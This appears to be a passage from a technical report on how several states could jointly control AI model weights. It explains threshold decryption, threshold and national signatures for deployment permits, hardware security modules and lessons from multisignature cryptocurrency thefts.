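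### Decrypting without assembling the key

ElGamal encryption, which Taher ElGamal published in 1985, suits this kind of shared key particularly well. To encrypt a data key M under the public key K, the training cluster picks a random number r and calculates two values:

A = g^r and B = M × K^r

The factor K^r is a mask that hides M. The cluster then deletes r. Someone who knew the project key s could recover the mask by raising A to the power s, since K^r and A^s both equal g^(r×s). Dividing B by the mask gives the data key.

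In threshold decryption, state i raises A to the power of its share sᵢ and releases this partial result. To combine the partial results, each is raised to the Lagrange coefficient that would multiply its share if the shares themselves were being combined, and the resulting powers are multiplied together instead of added.

In the example with the public key 25, suppose the data key is 13 and the cluster picks r = 6. It publishes A = 16⁶ = 35 and B = 13 × 25⁶ = 76, both modulo 389. States 1, 3 and 5 hold the shares 64, 41 and 58.

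| State | Partial result | Lagrange coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35⁶⁴ = 74 | 14 |
| 3 | 35⁴¹ = 343 | 23 |
| 5 | 35⁵⁸ = 337 | 61 |

The product 74¹⁴ × 343²³ × 337⁶¹ modulo 389 is 335, the mask. Dividing 76 by 335 modulo 389 gives 13, the data key. No state revealed its share, and nobody calculated the project key.

A dishonest state might release a false partial result, so each state attaches a proof. Everyone can calculate g^(sᵢ), the public counterpart of state i's share, from the numbers published during key generation. State i must prove that its partial result is A raised to the same exponent, sᵢ, without revealing sᵢ. It picks a random number w and publishes g^w and A^w. It then hashes all the public values to get an unpredictable number e, and publishes z = w + e × sᵢ. The others check that g^z equals g^w times the public counterpart raised to the power e, and that A^z equals A^w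 times the partial result raised to the power e. Except with negligible probability, both equations hold only if the exponents match. Because w is random, z doesn't reveal the share. If a proof fails, the others know which state is responsible, and any other state can take its place.

The project key and its shares stay secret no matter how many times the quorum decrypts, but whoever combines the partial results learns the data key. A host could therefore keep the data key for the checkpoint that the quorum agreed to release, but not the project key, which it could keep if it combined plain Shamir shares. The states should also encrypt their partial results for the machine that needs the data key. If they published them, any member that collected six could open its own copy of the checkpoint at home.

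Under the six-of-nine rule, six colluding states could still decrypt in secret, or pool their shares and rebuild the project key. The other three would receive no signal that this had happened.

Plain ElGamal also lets a member disguise what it wants decrypted. It could multiply A = 35 by 16 to get 171 and present this to the quorum as the encrypted key to some harmless file. The quorum's answer would be 206. Dividing this by the public key, 25, gives 335, the mask for the checkpoint, so the states would have unlocked a model they never discussed. To prevent this, the encryption has to be secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which someone submits altered ciphertexts and learns from the answers. For ElGamal, the cluster can attach a proof that ties the ciphertext to a particular file, and each state can check the proof before helping to decrypt.

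### Stolen checkpoints and quantum computers

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantum computer large enough to calculate an ElGamal private key from its public key, but a thief can copy an encrypted checkpoint and its encrypted data key now and keep them until one exists. Changing the project key later would not protect files that someone has already copied. The members would not have to steal anything, since each may keep an encrypted copy at home.

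How serious this is depends on how long the weights stay sensitive. A model's commercial value may fade within a few years as better ones appear, but its ability to help someone make a pathogen may still matter decades later. The weak point is the ElGamal encryption of the data keys rather than the encryption of the files, since the best known quantum search would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit data key. The project could store the encrypted data keys apart from the files, but it could not rule out that a determined government had obtained both. ElGamal alone is therefore unsuitable for weights that must stay secret for a long time.

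The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption and signatures by 2035. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) explains that the plan would still permit hybrids, which combine an older method with one designed to resist quantum computers, so that an attacker has to break both.

### Threshold decryption with lattices

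In 2024, NIST standardised ML-KEM as its main replacement for public-key encryption that quantum computers could break. A key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) uses a public key to create a fresh symmetric key and a ciphertext containing it. The project could use that symmetric key to encrypt the data key.

ML-KEM's security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its public key is in effect a large set of equations with small random errors in the answers. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would reveal the private key. To decrypt, the owner multiplies part of the ciphertext by the private key, obtains the message plus a small error, and rounds the error away.

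States can divide the multiplication much as they divide ElGamal decryption. But the exact size of the leftover error depends on the private key, so each partial result leaks a little information. The usual remedy is for each holder to add its own random noise, which requires larger numbers and ciphertexts.

ML-KEM's defence against altered ciphertexts is also awkward to divide among several parties. After decrypting, the key's owner encrypts the result again and checks that the ciphertexts match. A single computer can do this in its own memory, but a group of states would have to keep the result hidden from every member until the check succeeded. This would require computing hash functions on data that stayed divided throughout. Secure multiparty computation, a family of methods for calculating jointly on private inputs, can do this, but slowly.

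In *A Lattice-Based IND-CCA Threshold KEM from the BCHK+ Transform*, Lapiha and Prest compiled the overhead of earlier lattice schemes by Kraitsberg and colleagues and by Cong and colleagues, which use multiparty computation. Their design avoids multiparty computation by having the sender sign each ciphertext with a one-time key, and any state can publicly check the signature. The quorum then jointly creates a decryption key that works only for ciphertexts carrying that one-time key, so an attacker gains nothing by altering a ciphertext and signing it with a different key.

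*IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB* (Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) made this design much more compact. *Pilvi* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) focused on keeping the partial results small in a different scheme.

| Scheme | Ciphertext size | Reported cost of decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Kraitsberg and colleagues | 4 KiB | 4.3 seconds for 3-of-3, at least 114 rounds of messages |
| Cong and colleagues | Not given | 4.99 seconds plus network delays, over 136,000 rounds |
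| Lapiha and Prest | 450 KiB (540 KiB in a later estimate) | Three rounds, no running time given |
| Boudgoust and colleagues | About 30 KiB | Three rounds, no running time given |
| *Pilvi* | 14 to 58 KB | Partial results of 1 to 4 KB each |

This overhead would matter to a busy website, but hardly to a project that unlocks a few checkpoints a year. Even if each of the 136,000 rounds took a tenth of a second between continents, the procedure would take less than four hours. A 30-kilobyte ciphertext is negligible next to a 2-terabyte file.

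The greater problem is that the field is immature. Lapiha and Prest assume that a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, and their scheme cannot guarantee a correct result if some holders misbehave. The newer scheme has a version that can detect false partial results, but its published parameters fell short of the intended security because of a calculation error. Boudgoust (2026) gave corrected sizes in conference slides from May. The version with these checks has 30.4-kilobyte ciphertexts and supports up to 44 holders. Its security estimate covers about 33 million decryptions, far more than a joint AI project would need.

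Theory has advanced quickly since then. *Proving Threshold Regev PKE from Adaptive Hint-MLWE* (Hwang, Katsumata and colleagues, August 2026) notes that classical threshold encryption is close to maturity while the post-quantum kind is not. It gives the first security proof for a threshold version of the encryption underlying ML-KEM that keeps its numbers reasonably small, is compatible with protection against altered ciphertexts, and lets each holder reply with a single message. Single messages would suit governments, because each could finish its own review and respond when ready.

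*Adaptively CCA-Secure Threshold Decryption from Lattices with Polynomial Modulus* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who choose which key holders to corrupt as they go. This realistically models an intelligence service, which would look for the easiest targets after the states had divided the key.

### NIST's call for threshold schemes

NIST is collecting threshold designs through a public call, which it finalised in January 2026 as report IR 8214C. Teams first present a preview, then submit a specification, open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents. They must prove that each threshold scheme protects critical secrets even when some participants actively cheat. They must also argue that it withstands attackers who choose their targets during the protocol, and discuss how holders could recover from past leaks.

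For ML-KEM, the call focuses on the inner decryption step without the re-encryption check. Brandão and Peralta consider a threshold version of the complete standardised mechanism "likely impractical" because of the hashing. The inner step alone is unsafe if an attacker can submit ciphertexts freely, but a joint AI project could restrict submissions because its own cluster creates all the legitimate ciphertexts. Each state could record the hash of every encrypted data key when the cluster produces it, and refuse to process anything else. The cluster's host could still register a malicious ciphertext at that point, so the states would need some assurance about the software that creates the ciphertexts.

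According to NIST, the call attracted 60 preview write-ups in three rounds during 2026. Most concern signatures or general tools. The candidates for post-quantum decryption include Adamas, Holocron and Amber, which develops the compact lattice scheme further. TORTL proposes a way to generate both elliptic-curve and lattice keys without a dealer. The original timetable required complete packages by 19 October 2026, but NIST postponed confirming the deadlines until after the third round of talks, which ended on 13 October. NIST expects to publish an initial report in about 2027. That report may recommend further work, but the call will not produce a standard, so states that started a project now would be choosing among research designs.

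NIST has standardised ML-KEM, but that approval does not extend to the threshold schemes. The compact design by Boudgoust and colleagues relies on Ring-LWE and NTRU, two lattice problems with more algebraic structure than the one behind ML-KEM, so a project would need a separate assessment of it. Combining a lattice scheme with ElGamal would not protect the weights against a quantum attack on lattices, because a quantum computer would also break ElGamal. It would be more useful to combine the lattice scheme with HQC, an encryption method that is based on error-correcting codes and that NIST plans to standardise. *Constant-Round Secure Distributed Decoding and HQC Threshold Decryption* (Giorgi, Laguillaumie and colleagues, 2026) presents a threshold version of HQC, and a team called THQC has entered one in NIST's call.

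### Symmetric keys as a fallback

The states could avoid public-key encryption. For each checkpoint, the training cluster would create a new data key, encrypt the file with it, split the key with Shamir's scheme, send one share to each state and delete the key. A quorum would later combine its shares to recover the key. Even a quantum computer cannot recover the key from fewer shares than a quorum holds, and the file's symmetric encryption is also expected to withstand quantum attacks.

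The usual objections to Shamir's scheme are much weaker here. The cluster that deals the shares already has the plaintext weights, and it would also create the data key if ElGamal were used. Combining the shares reveals the key to only one checkpoint, and threshold decryption reveals that key too. With either method, a dishonest host could secretly save the data key.

The main difference is administrative. With a public key, the cluster can encrypt a thousand checkpoints without contacting anyone, whereas symmetric keys require it to deliver nine secret shares for each one. A thousand 32-byte shares take up only 32 kilobytes, but each state has to receive, check and protect every share for as long as the checkpoint matters. If a state is offline or loses its shares of some checkpoints, it can no longer help to unlock those checkpoints. Delivery must also resist quantum attack. Couriers could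 take each state a long-term symmetric key for receiving its shares, but anyone who obtained six of these keys and intercepted the shares sent under them could open every checkpoint.

In a variant without a dealer, the states would use Ingemarsson and Simmons's method to create a stock of divided keys in advance by adding up their own contributions. The cluster would still have to learn each key to encrypt with it. Alternatively, the states could keep one symmetric key permanently divided and use multiparty computation to encrypt and decrypt the data keys. Two teams in NIST's call, MPC MINIons and Symphony, propose threshold versions of AES, the standard symmetric cipher. With this approach, the cluster would need the states' help for every checkpoint it saved.

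A cautious project could derive each data key from two random halves. The cluster would encrypt one half with ElGamal and distribute the other as Shamir shares. A thief with a quantum computer could recover the ElGamal half but would still need six shares of the other. A spy who intercepted six shares in transit would still need a quorum to decrypt the ElGamal half. This requires no untested lattice scheme, but the cluster would have to deliver new shares for every checkpoint.

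## Threshold signatures as permission to deploy

A jointly signed permit can limit how an operator uses weights that a quorum has already decrypted, provided that the weights stay on machines that cannot run them without a valid permit. The members would divide the signing key in the same way as the project key, but these should be separate keys so that nobody can disguise a request to decrypt as a request to sign. Separate keys can also have different thresholds.

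### What a permit would contain

A permit would be a short file in a fixed format that both machines and officials can read. If the members let one country's health service use the model, the permit might look like this:

| Field | Example | How the machine could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, settings and safety filters | Hashes the files it has loaded |
| Site | Identity keys of 512 chips in one data centre | Compares them with the key inside each chip |
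| Software | Hash of the program that runs the model | Hashes the program at start-up |
| Purpose | Clinical support in public hospitals | Only indirectly, through the software |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027 | Reads a protected internal clock |
| Permit number | 17, replacing 16 | Remembers the highest number it has accepted |

The purpose is the hardest term to enforce, because a chip multiplies numbers and cannot distinguish a hospital's question from a defence ministry's. The approved software could accept requests only from users with hospital credentials, but a doctor with a login could still use the model for another purpose.

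The model's hash should cover the safety filters as well as the weights, or the operator could remove the filters without invalidating the permit. But every harmless change also alters the hash. Operators often store weights with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper chips, and each conversion would need a new permit.

Short permits are safer than long ones that the members can revoke. To revoke a permit, the members have to get a message to the machine, which the host state can prevent by cutting the cable, whereas a short permit soon expires without any message. But short permits make the hospitals depend on regular renewals, and under a six-of-nine rule any four states could switch off the hospitals' system by refusing to sign.

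### How FROST makes a joint signature

FROST lets m of n holders produce one signature that looks as if a single owner had made it. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the protocol for the Internet Research Task Force. It was published as RFC 9591, which is not a formal internet standard.

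Each state starts with a Shamir share of the signing key, which the states can create without a dealer, as they would the project key. A coordinator passes messages between them. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. **Commitments.** Each participating state i picks two random numbers for one-time use, called nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ. It keeps them secret and sends the coordinator Dᵢ = g^(dᵢ) and Eᵢ = g^(eᵢ).
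2. **Request.** The coordinator sends every participant the permit and the full list of commitments. Each state checks that its own commitments are on the list and that it approves of the permit.
3. **Challenge.** Each state hashes the public key, the permit, the list and each participant's number to get a binding factor ρᵢ for every participant. It multiplies all the values Dᵢ × Eᵢ^(ρᵢ) together to get R. It then hashes R, the public key and the permit to get a number c, the challenge.
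4. **Partial signatures.** Each state calculates zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + c × λᵢ × sᵢ, where sᵢ is its share and λᵢ its Lagrange coefficient, and sends zᵢ to the coordinator.
5. **Aggregation.** The coordinator adds up the partial signatures to get z. The signature consists of R and z.
6. **Verification.** Anyone with the public key K can recalculate c and check that g^z = R × K^c.

The last equation holds because the terms λᵢsᵢ add up to the signing key and the nonce terms add up to the exponent hidden in R.

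We can show this with the small numbers from the earlier examples, using a signing key of 42 and a public key of 25. Suppose the hash functions give the binding factors below and a challenge of 12.

| State | Nonces | Binding factor | Combined nonce | Coefficient × share | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 5 | 3 | 27 | 23 | 12 |
| 3 | 40 and 9 | 7 | 6 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 20 and 30 | 2 | 80 | 46 | 50 |

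For state 1, the combined nonce is 12 + 3 × 5 = 27, and the partial signature is 27 + 12 × 23 = 303, which is 12 modulo 97. The commitments multiply to R = 169 modulo 389, and the partial signatures add up to 132, which is 35 modulo 97. A machine that receives the signature (169, 35) calculates that 16³⁵ and 169 × 25¹² both equal 330 modulo 389, so it accepts the permit.

The binding factors prevent a forgery that affected earlier protocols. In those protocols, a dishonest participant could open many signing sessions at once and combine the partial signatures into a valid signature on a message that nobody had approved. In FROST, each partial signature is valid for only one message and one list of commitments.

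The coordinator learns no secrets. Even if it conspires with m−1 of the states, it cannot forge a signature, though it can stall the process. The states can also send their messages to one another without a coordinator. As in threshold decryption, the others can identify a state that sends a false partial result, but here they have to exclude it and start again. If a state stops responding, the others have to notice this themselves.

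One version of FROST produces signatures that pass verification in ordinary software for Ed25519, a common signature system. A chip would therefore need only one public key and standard code to check them, and its designers would not have to know how many states held shares of the signing key.

### Why nonces must never be reused

A nonce hides the signing key in a signature only if it is never reused. Suppose the sole owner of the key 42 signs two messages with the same nonce, 16, and the challenges are 12 and 20. The signatures contain 16 + 12 × 42 and 16 + 20 × 42, which are 35 and 80 modulo 97. Anyone can subtract 35 from 80 to get 45, then divide by 8, the difference between the challenges, to get 42 modulo 97.

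FROST uses two nonces with changing binding factors, so this subtraction is not enough. But three partial signatures made with the same pair of nonces give three equations in three unknowns, which can be solved for the state's share. That would expose only one share, but if six states ran the same faulty software, it could expose the whole key. Nonces could repeat simply because someone restored a signing machine from a backup that still contained unused nonces, or because the machine's random number generator repeated itself, as the one in the HTC phone did.

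Much signature software avoids bad randomness by calculating the nonce from the key and the message. This is safe for a single signer because the same message always produces the same signature. In a group, a dishonest participant could request a second signature on the same permit and change its own commitments, so that the honest states would reuse their nonces with a different challenge. Connolly and colleagues therefore have each state generate its nonces by hashing 32 fresh random bytes with its share, and delete the nonces after use.

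### One joint signature or several national ones

The members could also enforce a threshold without FROST. Each state would sign the permit with its own ordinary key, and the machine would check that at least six of the nine signatures were valid. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, so the space saved by a joint signature is trivial next to terabytes of weights.

The important difference is that a list of national signatures shows which governments approved the deployment, while a FROST signature looks the same whichever six states took part. A member that did not participate therefore can't tell from the permit who did. This secrecy could protect a small state from an outside power that wanted to punish it for its vote, but it would also let a government deny having approved a deployment that went badly.

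The states could keep the partial signatures as evidence, but these can be forged. Six states that pool their shares can work out the whole polynomial, including the shares of the other three. They could then fabricate a partial signature from a state that had refused.

Other variants keep the signers accountable. In a multisignature, the signing states combine their signatures into one and attach a list of their names. The machine combines the listed states' public keys, checks the signature against the combined key and counts the names. Other schemes encrypt the names for an auditor and include a proof that the encrypted list is correct. Outsiders learn only that a quorum approved, but the auditor can identify the signers if there is an inquiry. The states could also divide the auditor's key.

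With a joint signature, the threshold depends entirely on how the states distributed the shares, and a machine cannot check it. With national signatures, the machine checks the threshold itself, but it must store nine keys and receive an update whenever a member joins, leaves or loses a key.

### Protection against quantum computers

FROST is not designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The threat is less urgent for permits than for encrypted checkpoints, because a forger who gets a quantum computer in 2040 gains nothing from a permit that expired in 2027. Hardware is the main concern, because a chip with a fixed public key would accept new forgeries for as long as it remained in use.

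ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature that NIST standardised in 2024, is difficult to split among several signers. In the ordinary scheme, the signer computes a candidate signature. If it would leak information about the key, the signer discards it and tries again. A group has to do this without revealing the discarded candidates, and in some designs the chance that every member's attempt succeeds falls quickly as the group grows. Some published schemes let small groups produce signatures that an ordinary ML-DSA verifier accepts. Others handle larger groups but need a new signature format. NIST has not approved any of these designs.

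National signatures avoid the difficulty, since each state can use an ordinary ML-DSA key. A signature at the middle security level is 3,309 bytes, so six take up about 20 kilobytes. This seems the better choice for nine governments designing a permit system now, because it needs no experimental cryptography, identifies the signers and lets the machine count the signatures. A joint signature makes more sense if the project must use existing equipment that can check only one key.

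### Signed software and signed models

Software distributors already use quorums of signatures. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, assigns different tasks to different keys and can require a minimum number of a task's keys to sign. The root keys are the most important, because they sign the list of all the other keys. The specification keeps them off machines that sign automatically, so that a break-in at an update server does not compromise them. Replacing the root keys requires a quorum of the old keys and a quorum of the new ones to sign the new list. AI chips could update their list of nine national keys in the same way.

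Signing tools for AI models are newer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a program that can sign and verify models of any size or format. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer led the work for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a model is usually not the one that deploys it, so the deploying team needs a way to detect substitutions. *Signing ML Artifacts*, which the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in September 2025, aims to make records about models tamper-proof, as well as the model files.

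These tools check where a model came from. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user checks that a model was signed by the identity claimed for it. A company can sign a model that its government has forbidden it to deploy, and the check will still succeed. A joint project could reuse the method of hashing and signing very large files, but it would have to add the quorum, the terms of use, and machines that will not run the model without both.

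Sigstore, the open-source signing service behind that project, also records signatures in a public log. A joint project could use such a log to expose secret agreements. Six colluding states can sign a permit without telling the other three. If the machines also required proof that the permit appears in a log that all nine states monitor, the other three would know about the deployment, though they could not stop it.

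### Chips that accept only jointly signed rules

Three linked papers from 2025 propose building this kind of control into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" that could enforce rules about the chip's use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that this processor could accept only updates that chosen parties had approved.

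The political side of the design comes from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). In the basic version, the manufacturer would store the public keys of several major states or blocs in each processor, which would accept new rules only if all of them had signed. Each set of rules would expire after, for example, three months. If the states could not agree on a replacement, a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the old rules to keep the processors from locking.

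Aarne and Petrie also consider a k-of-n vote, in which states might have different numbers of votes. They expect major states to resist it, because the others could adopt rules that slowed down the chips or models one country relied on. Requiring unanimity prevents this but makes new restrictions hard to pass, since the state most willing to take risks can block them. A high threshold for deployment permits has the opposite effect, because nothing runs without signatures and the most cautious states can withhold theirs. A project that used the same high threshold for both would make it hard to deploy models and hard to add safety rules.

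Expiry dates can themselves be abused. A state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign an update. If extensions needed only a few signatures, some states could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for extensions, having chips report which rules they are running, and keeping the signing keys in devices that number everything they sign. The numbering would prevent the devices from signing two conflicting sets of rules.

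These chips remain a proposal, and early versions will probably compromise on security, according to the first of the three papers. This section also assumes that a chip would still enforce its rules if its owner physically attacked it. The report examines that assumption in its discussion of accelerator memory.

### How thieves have defeated quorums

Cryptocurrency companies have protected large sums with m-of-n signatures for years, and government hackers have attacked these companies. The resulting thefts are the best available evidence of how such quorums fail.

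Ronin, a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity, required five of its nine validators (the computers that approve transactions) to authorise a withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, attackers used five validators' keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI valued the theft at $620 million and attributed it to North Korean hackers.

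Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine validators. The attackers reached all four by compromising one employee through targeted fake messages. The fifth validator they used belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attackers used it to get the last signature.

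The five-of-nine rule had therefore not protected the money against outsiders who could break into one company. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, because Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Fortune (2022) reported that the theft was discovered when a user could not withdraw funds, and that Sky Mavis would raise the threshold to eight of nine signatures. A higher threshold helps only if different people control the keys. If one contractor ran the signing machines of four member states, it would be in the same position as Sky Mavis.

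A theft in November 2026 shows that dividing a key among many independent holders may not protect it. Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, divided its keys among 150 validators. According to White, in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, 100 of them had to take part in each signature, and the key changed every three days. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) says that an attacker used stolen key shares to make valid signatures outside the network and took about $12.6 million. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* relays the company's explanation that a flaw in a networking library let the attacker run code on the validators' machines and extract the shares. One flaw exposed many validators because they ran the same software, even though they had different owners.

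### What the Bybit signers saw

On 21 February 2025, in the largest of the quorum thefts, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost 401,347 ether and other assets, worth about $1.5 billion according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The wallet required three signatures, and the attackers didn't need any keys because three authorised people signed the transaction.

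The signers used a web interface from another company, Safe. Earlier that month, as the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recounts, attackers had tricked a Safe developer and stolen temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. They then altered the interface's code. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) found that the altered code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them approved a routine transfer, the code substituted a different transaction, sent it to the signer's device for signature, and then restored the original details on the web page. The substituted transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet, which let the attackers empty it.

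The signers probably had a chance to notice the false transaction. Each used a separate hardware device to sign, and some such devices can display the transaction. But Rivas and colleagues show that the real and false transactions would both have appeared mostly as long strings of characters. The clearest difference was a field that had changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with a 1 in that field the month before. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM says the signers approved without checking the full details on the device.

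*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2025) points out that the signers all used the same compromised interface. Adding signers would have done little, because they would have seen the same false page.

When signing is automatic, nobody has a chance to notice a bad request. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Donnelly explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026) that nobody stole the keys, because Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote. Unlike a busy exchange, which has to pay out around the clock without human approval, a joint AI project doesn't need automatic signing, but its members might be tempted to automate a permit that they renew every three months.

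### Signing on each state's own equipment

The Bybit theft suggests that a joint project should require each state to calculate and display what it is about to sign on equipment it controls, with software it wrote or checked itself. The coordinator may send the permit, but no state should rely on the coordinator's description of it. Connolly and colleagues likewise recommend that participants in FROST check each message before signing it.

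The display should show the terms in words, such as the model's name, the site, the purpose and the dates. Officials cannot judge a bare hash, so the state's own machine should look up the hash in the state's record of evaluated models and show the matching entry. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than the company needed, which made its transactions hard to read. A permit format should therefore have a few fixed fields and no way to include program code. A second machine could reject any permit that broke standing limits, such as one that lasted longer than a year or named an unknown site.

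Before signing, officials from the different states could read the permit's hash to one another over a separate line. This would show whether they all had the same file, but it would not reveal a false file if they had all received the same one.

A member state that keeps only an encrypted checkpoint can hash the encrypted file, but it can't independently hash the weights inside. The permit should include both hashes, and the training cluster should sign a record linking them when it saves the checkpoint. The states would still have to trust the cluster's software to link the hashes correctly, because an incorrect link could lead them to evaluate one model and sign a permit for another.

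## Hardware security modules and key ceremonies

Each state needs a safe place for its share of the project key and for its signing key. Banks and governments usually keep valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses them only under set conditions. A computer sends the HSM data to sign or decrypt, and the HSM returns the result without releasing the key. Many HSMs can also require several people to approve an operation. This resembles threshold cryptography, but the protection usually fails if someone breaks into the device.

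### How an HSM enforces a quorum

VeriSign, which maintains the internet's central directory of domains, describes one such device in its *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008). A removable token about the size of a cassette tape stores the private key and signs with it. The private key leaves the token only in encrypted form, when an operator backs it up to a second token. During set-up, the owners link up to 16 plastic keys to the token and choose how many will be required to enable signing. Each holder keeps one plastic key and a PIN. To enable signing, the required number of holders insert their plastic keys into a number pad one at a time and type their PINs.

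The token holds the whole private key and enforces the quorum rule. The plastic keys contain serial numbers but no part of the private key, so a thief who can extract the private key from the token doesn't need them. A thief who has all 16 plastic keys and their PINs still needs the token.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) covers two newer makes of HSM, Keyper and Thales Luna. IANA administers internet names and numbers, and the policy governs the signing key on which the security of domain names depends. Three of seven officers must present credentials to activate either make. For backup, a Keyper encrypts the signing key with a storage master key and writes the result to smart cards, while a Luna copies the signing key to a backup HSM, protected by a "domain key". The operators divide the storage master key or domain key among seven other people with a 5-of-7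 secret sharing scheme. Routine signing therefore relies on the HSM to enforce the quorum, while disaster recovery relies on secret sharing.

Unlocking an HSM is different from approving a particular request. In VeriSign's example, the plastic keys enable signing, so the HSM would sign whatever the attached computer sent it. IANA requires enough officers to stay in the room while the HSM is active. Some other HSMs accept digitally signed approvals over a network, and each approval can name the exact operation, such as decrypting one data key. Such approvals would suit a joint AI project better, although each official would still need a screen that reliably shows what they are approving, as the Bybit theft showed.

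### A whole key in one device or a share in each

The simplest arrangement for nine states would be a single HSM that holds the whole project key and requires six of nine cards to use it. One advantage over threshold decryption is that the HSM runs an ordinary algorithm, so the states could use standard ML-KEM to resist quantum computers instead of experimental lattice schemes.

The HSM would have to be located in some country, and the host could try to break into it. The other states might notice a missing HSM at the next ceremony, but the host could work on a backup copy for years without interrupting anything. A flaw in the software that counts the cards would be just as serious. Threshold decryption avoids both dangers because no device ever holds the project key.

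The states can combine threshold cryptography with HSMs by giving each state its own HSM, on its own territory, with one share inside. The HSM would calculate the state's partial result and release only that. A thief would have to break into six HSMs in six countries. Each state could also use its HSM's quorum feature to require approval from, for example, both its foreign ministry and its AI safety institute, so that no single official could use the share.

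Standard HSMs are not built for threshold cryptography, which would require the device to take part in distributed key generation, calculate partial results and prove them correct without releasing its key share. Some HSMs can run a customer's program inside the protected area, but the states would have to write and check that program, and a certificate for the standard device would not cover it.

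Another version would need only standard HSM functions. Each state's HSM would hold an ordinary ML-KEM key. The training cluster would split each data key as in the symmetric fallback, but encrypt each share under the receiving state's key and store all nine encrypted shares beside the checkpoint. At the middle security level, the nine ML-KEM ciphertexts would take about 10 kilobytes. The cluster would not need couriers or a response from any state. An HSM can also hold the ordinary signing key that a state uses for national signatures on permits.

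No state can easily check how well another guards its HSM. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, Anderson cites a claim that the US Strategic Air Command disliked the new code locks so much that it kept the authorisation codes for Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, and misled presidents about it. Others say the zeros were only a secondary code. A government that found its internal quorum inconvenient could similarly weaken it, and its partners would probably not find out.

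### What tamper resistance can do

An HSM can erase its key when its sensors detect drilling or other interference, but erasing a key completely is difficult. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, one American nuclear control device carried an explosive charge to destroy its contents, but in tests, chip fragments a millimetre across survived. The designers then rewrote the software to store each key as two components more than a millimetre apart, so that no surviving fragment would contain both.

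Commercial HSMs get less extreme protection. VeriSign warned that "tamper-resistant hardware is not tamper-proof", and kept its own HSMs behind four separate physical checkpoints with hand and retina scanners. These measures protect against intruders but not against the owner of the building, so each state should keep its own HSM on its own territory.

### Equipment from a partner or a rival

The maker of an HSM may be a greater danger than a burglar, because it can build in a weakness before delivery. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a cipher machine maker in neutral Switzerland, and had sold rigged machines to other governments for decades.

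Many buyers rely on certification under FIPS 140-3, the current US federal standard for cryptographic devices, or its predecessor, FIPS 140-2. A laboratory tests a particular version of the hardware and software, and the American and Canadian authorities issue the certificate. The standard has four levels, with the strictest physical requirements at level 4. A certificate is good evidence that the tested version runs approved algorithms correctly and meets the requirements for resisting tampering. It doesn't show that the delivered device matches the tested one, or rule out a hidden function that the maker added and the tests were not designed to find.

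Certification also takes time, and certificates expire. IANA accepts HSMs that passed FIPS 140-2 at level 4, even if their certificates are now historical, and HSMs at level 3 of FIPS 140-3, even if the review is still under way. For a joint project, requiring FIPS certification would also give one member's government influence over which products qualify. The CircleID commentary *dnssec root signature almost there* noted, without objecting, that American rules for the internet's root key had left only one possible source for the HSM.

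Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia dealt with the same suspicions over the seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban. Each sensor generated its own key inside the sealed package, so neither side could have loaded a known key beforehand. But if one side built the equipment, the other would suspect hidden functions. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the designers proposed that one side build several devices and the other dismantle a sample.

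Suppose one state builds ten HSMs and its partner picks eight at random to take apart, leaving two for use. If the builder rigged one device, the chance that it is among the remaining two is 20%. If the builder rigged two and needs both, the chance that both remain is 1 in 45. Rigging all ten guarantees that the partner opens a rigged one. The method deters cheating only if the partner can recognise a rigged device, and a small change deep inside a chip is difficult to find even with a good laboratory. The method also does not cover software updates that the maker supplies later.

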